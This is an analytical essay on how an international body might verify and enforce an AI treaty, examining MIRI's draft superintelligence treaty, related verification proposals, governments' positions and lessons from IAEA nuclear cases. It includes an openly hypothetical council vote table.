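The most detailed proposal for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people at every mental task. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty, and council members would pay the regular budget.

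Under the draft, the council decides whether a state has violated the treaty. It can then require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other states use force. But it acts only by consensus, and the draft does not exclude an accused member from the decision. The United States and China could therefore each block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own sites, which also requires consensus.

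Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the IAEA's Board, but no government has a veto on the Board. The council is more like the Security Council, because it gives vetoes to the two countries most able to build what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues defend the design as a reflection of "underlying geopolitical realities", and they are probably right that neither country would join a body that could outvote it. The drawback is that the council could find any country in violation except those two.

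The draft tries to make up for this by letting the two powers check each other. Each runs its own verification effort and receives everything that the treaty's technical body learns. If a state has "credible evidence" that another is trying to build superintelligence, it may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. It should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it does not need a finding. The council reviews the action afterwards, and the state that acted could veto any criticism if it was a member.

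Each power would therefore decide by itself whether the other had complied, with force as the final penalty. The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes left inspectors unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium. An attack by one nuclear-armed country on another would also risk nuclear war.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests gentler steps. An international verifier that found ambiguous signs of a violation could ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive checks or a pause in computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. This graduated approach suits uncertain evidence better than a single verdict, but somebody would still need the authority to make an American or Chinese company stop its computers. Researchers have worked out much more about how to detect a breach than about who would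 declare one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on detecting hidden violations and leaves out enforcement, and Wasil and colleagues leave to future work the question of who should make an AI body's key decisions and how.

### Where governments stand

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has come closest to asking for such a body. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, he urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "independent, credible oversight", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and methods to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He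 also wanted companies that build AI to be accountable, as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology are. These proposals leave open who would decide whether a government had complied, and by what vote.

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is mainly about companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact, which Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the talks would include them. But checks on developers would not by themselves give anyone the power to find a state in breach.

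The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is weaker still. Its text, which the Government of the Netherlands published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), describes the risks of the most advanced models as "inherently global". In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it is too weak. Neither the United States nor China signed.

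The American government has so far preferred to deal with AI companies directly. In September 2026 President Trump brought together executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

### Illustration: a council votes on the United States or China

Suppose governments created an AI agency with a board like the IAEA's, which would have 35 seats and no vetoes and would decide by a simple majority of the votes cast. Suppose also that its members were the 35 governments on the IAEA Board when it voted on Iran in September 2026. Seventeen of them, including the United States, sponsored the resolution, and six others voted for it. Three, including China, voted against it, eight abstained, and one could not vote.

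The table shows how these governments might vote if inspectors had good evidence against one of the two AI powers. It assumes the accused state can vote. The numbers are invented to show how the rule works and are not forecasts.

| Accused | Assumed behaviour | For, against, abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The 17 sponsors vote yes, the three opponents vote no, everyone else abstains | 17–3–14 | Finding |
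| China | Six sponsors abstain to protect trade, and the eight who abstained on Iran vote no | 11–11–12 | No finding, because a tie fails |
| United States | The 17 sponsors vote no and every other voting member votes yes | 17–17–0 | No finding, because a tie fails |
| United States | Only the United States and five allies vote no, eight governments vote yes, the rest abstain | 8–6–20 | Finding |

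A finding against China looks quite possible, because it would pass if the governments that sponsored the Iran resolution stayed together. But most of them trade far more with China than with Iran, and the vote would fail if about a third of them dropped out and the usual abstainers sided with China.

A finding against the United States would be much harder to pass. If US partners voted against it as a bloc, it would fail even if every other government able to vote supported it. It could pass with eight votes if most of those partners abstained, but there is no example in the IAEA's history of American allies letting that happen. The Board's handling of South Korea suggests that members would avoid a vote and let the chair read out an agreed statement.

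If the council did make a finding, the path after it would probably look like this:

1. The council reports the accused power to the Security Council.
2. The Security Council puts the report on its agenda. This is a procedural decision, which needs nine of 15 votes and which no member can veto.
3. The accused power vetoes any sanctions. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on some decisions about peaceful settlement, but not on sanctions.
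4. The General Assembly debates the veto, as it has done since 2022, and may recommend measures that no state has to adopt.
5. Governments that accept the finding impose their own restrictions.

Cutting off access to advanced chips as a penalty for noncompliance would hurt China more than the United States. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, that TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and that the American company NVIDIA dominates chip design. The United States and its partners could therefore use a finding to justify cutting China off, while few governments could do the same to the United States. China would see this before signing, so it would probably insist on a veto.

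The JCPOA's snapback procedure got around the veto. An AI treaty could borrow the idea by making some benefit, such as access to chips, lapse after a finding unless members voted to continue it. However, the permanent members, who accepted snapback for use against Iran, would be much less willing to accept it for use against themselves.

### Evidence without particles

In Iran and Syria, inspectors found uranium particles years after the work that produced them. AI inspectors would have no comparable evidence, because once a company has deleted its files, the chips it used to train a model would show little or nothing about how they had been used. Inspectors would depend on computer logs and records of electricity use, network traffic and purchases, much of which would belong to the company under suspicion.

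An inventory can also show that uranium is missing from a store, but it would not reveal that somebody had copied a model, because the original stays where it was. The copy could run in another country within hours.

Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because developers need thousands of them and a few firms make them. MIRI's draft would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100s to be in a declared facility. It would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at full speed, so the largest undeclared cluster would take

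10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week,

to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. A state that wanted to break the ban quickly would need a larger cluster, which inspectors could look for.

AI Frontiers argues that this approach will fail because smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips, rivals will learn to make their own, and better software reduces the need for them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees, arguing in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. AI Frontiers' objections are strongest against a plan to prevent anyone from having capable AI. They matter less for detecting noncompliance by the United States or China, because those countries' most powerful systems need enormous data centres that are difficult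 to hide.

It would be harder to find out what happens inside those data centres. Brundage calls this the "last mile" and says inspectors may know exactly where the ten largest sites are without knowing whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. He adds that the decisive change might take hours or less, whereas the JCPOA was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb. The Board took more than six years to get from questions about Iran's undeclared sites to a finding, and an AI agency that took that long would be ruling on models no longer in use.

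Private companies also make it harder to say who committed the breach. Under the nuclear rule, South Korea was responsible for what its scientists did with uranium, whether or not ministers knew. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule, as MIRI's draft does. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that the fault may lie with a cloud provider, a customer who rented its computers, or a government behind either. It suggests requiring companies and host governments to report violations, because they should usually notice them before an international verifier does. A government that failed to report a violation would then be in breach itself, and that failure would be easier to prove than a secret order to a company.

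Under an AI agreement, insiders might be the best substitute for the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors collect. Defectors exposed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty that had no inspectors. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against people who report violations and would have states offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employed about 5,000 technical researchers in 2025, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But a single witness can lie or misunderstand, and a government accused on such evidence would call it fabricated, as North Korea did with the satellite pictures.

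### What the nuclear cases suggest

An AI agency should keep the people who establish facts apart from the governments that vote on them, as Findlay recommends for the IAEA. Amano's conclusion about Syria's reactor was right, although half the Board did not support the finding based on it. The fact-finders also need a head whom no single government can remove. The United States could not remove ElBaradei, but under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could refuse the head of the technical body a second term. Even with these protections, the agency would depend on intelligence from governments and data from companies.

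The treaty should also define a breach in advance, which the nuclear texts do not do. A limit on computing operations would be clear, and MIRI's draft also presumes that unauthorised training above the limit is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 27 times as many. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and governments could bargain over each reduction.

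Findings without punishment, like those on Romania and Libya, would probably also help. The United States or China might tolerate a finding that recorded a company's violation and the government's correction of it, especially if the first few cases were minor. But Romania and Libya had already admitted their breaches, so their cases offer little guidance on a power that denies any breach.

A state found in breach needs to know how to end the case. The IAEA's phrase "no longer outstanding" was unclear enough that Iran could misread its status. MIRI's draft sets conditions for ending Protective Actions but none for lifting a finding. It should list the documents, visits and tests that would be enough to lift one. Such a list would help only if the government wants to resolve the case, as Syria's did after Assad fell.

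Negotiators should expect an accused power to retaliate by cutting off monitoring, as Iran has done repeatedly. The measures Iran had accepted voluntarily were the easiest for it to withdraw, and it held the camera recordings itself. An AI treaty should make the essential monitoring compulsory and send the data to the agency as inspectors collect it. The agency would then keep the data collected before a dispute, but it could still lose access afterwards. MIRI's draft treaty would require a state that withdraws to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips during a one-year notice period. If the United States or China refused, the other members would have no peaceful way to make it comply.
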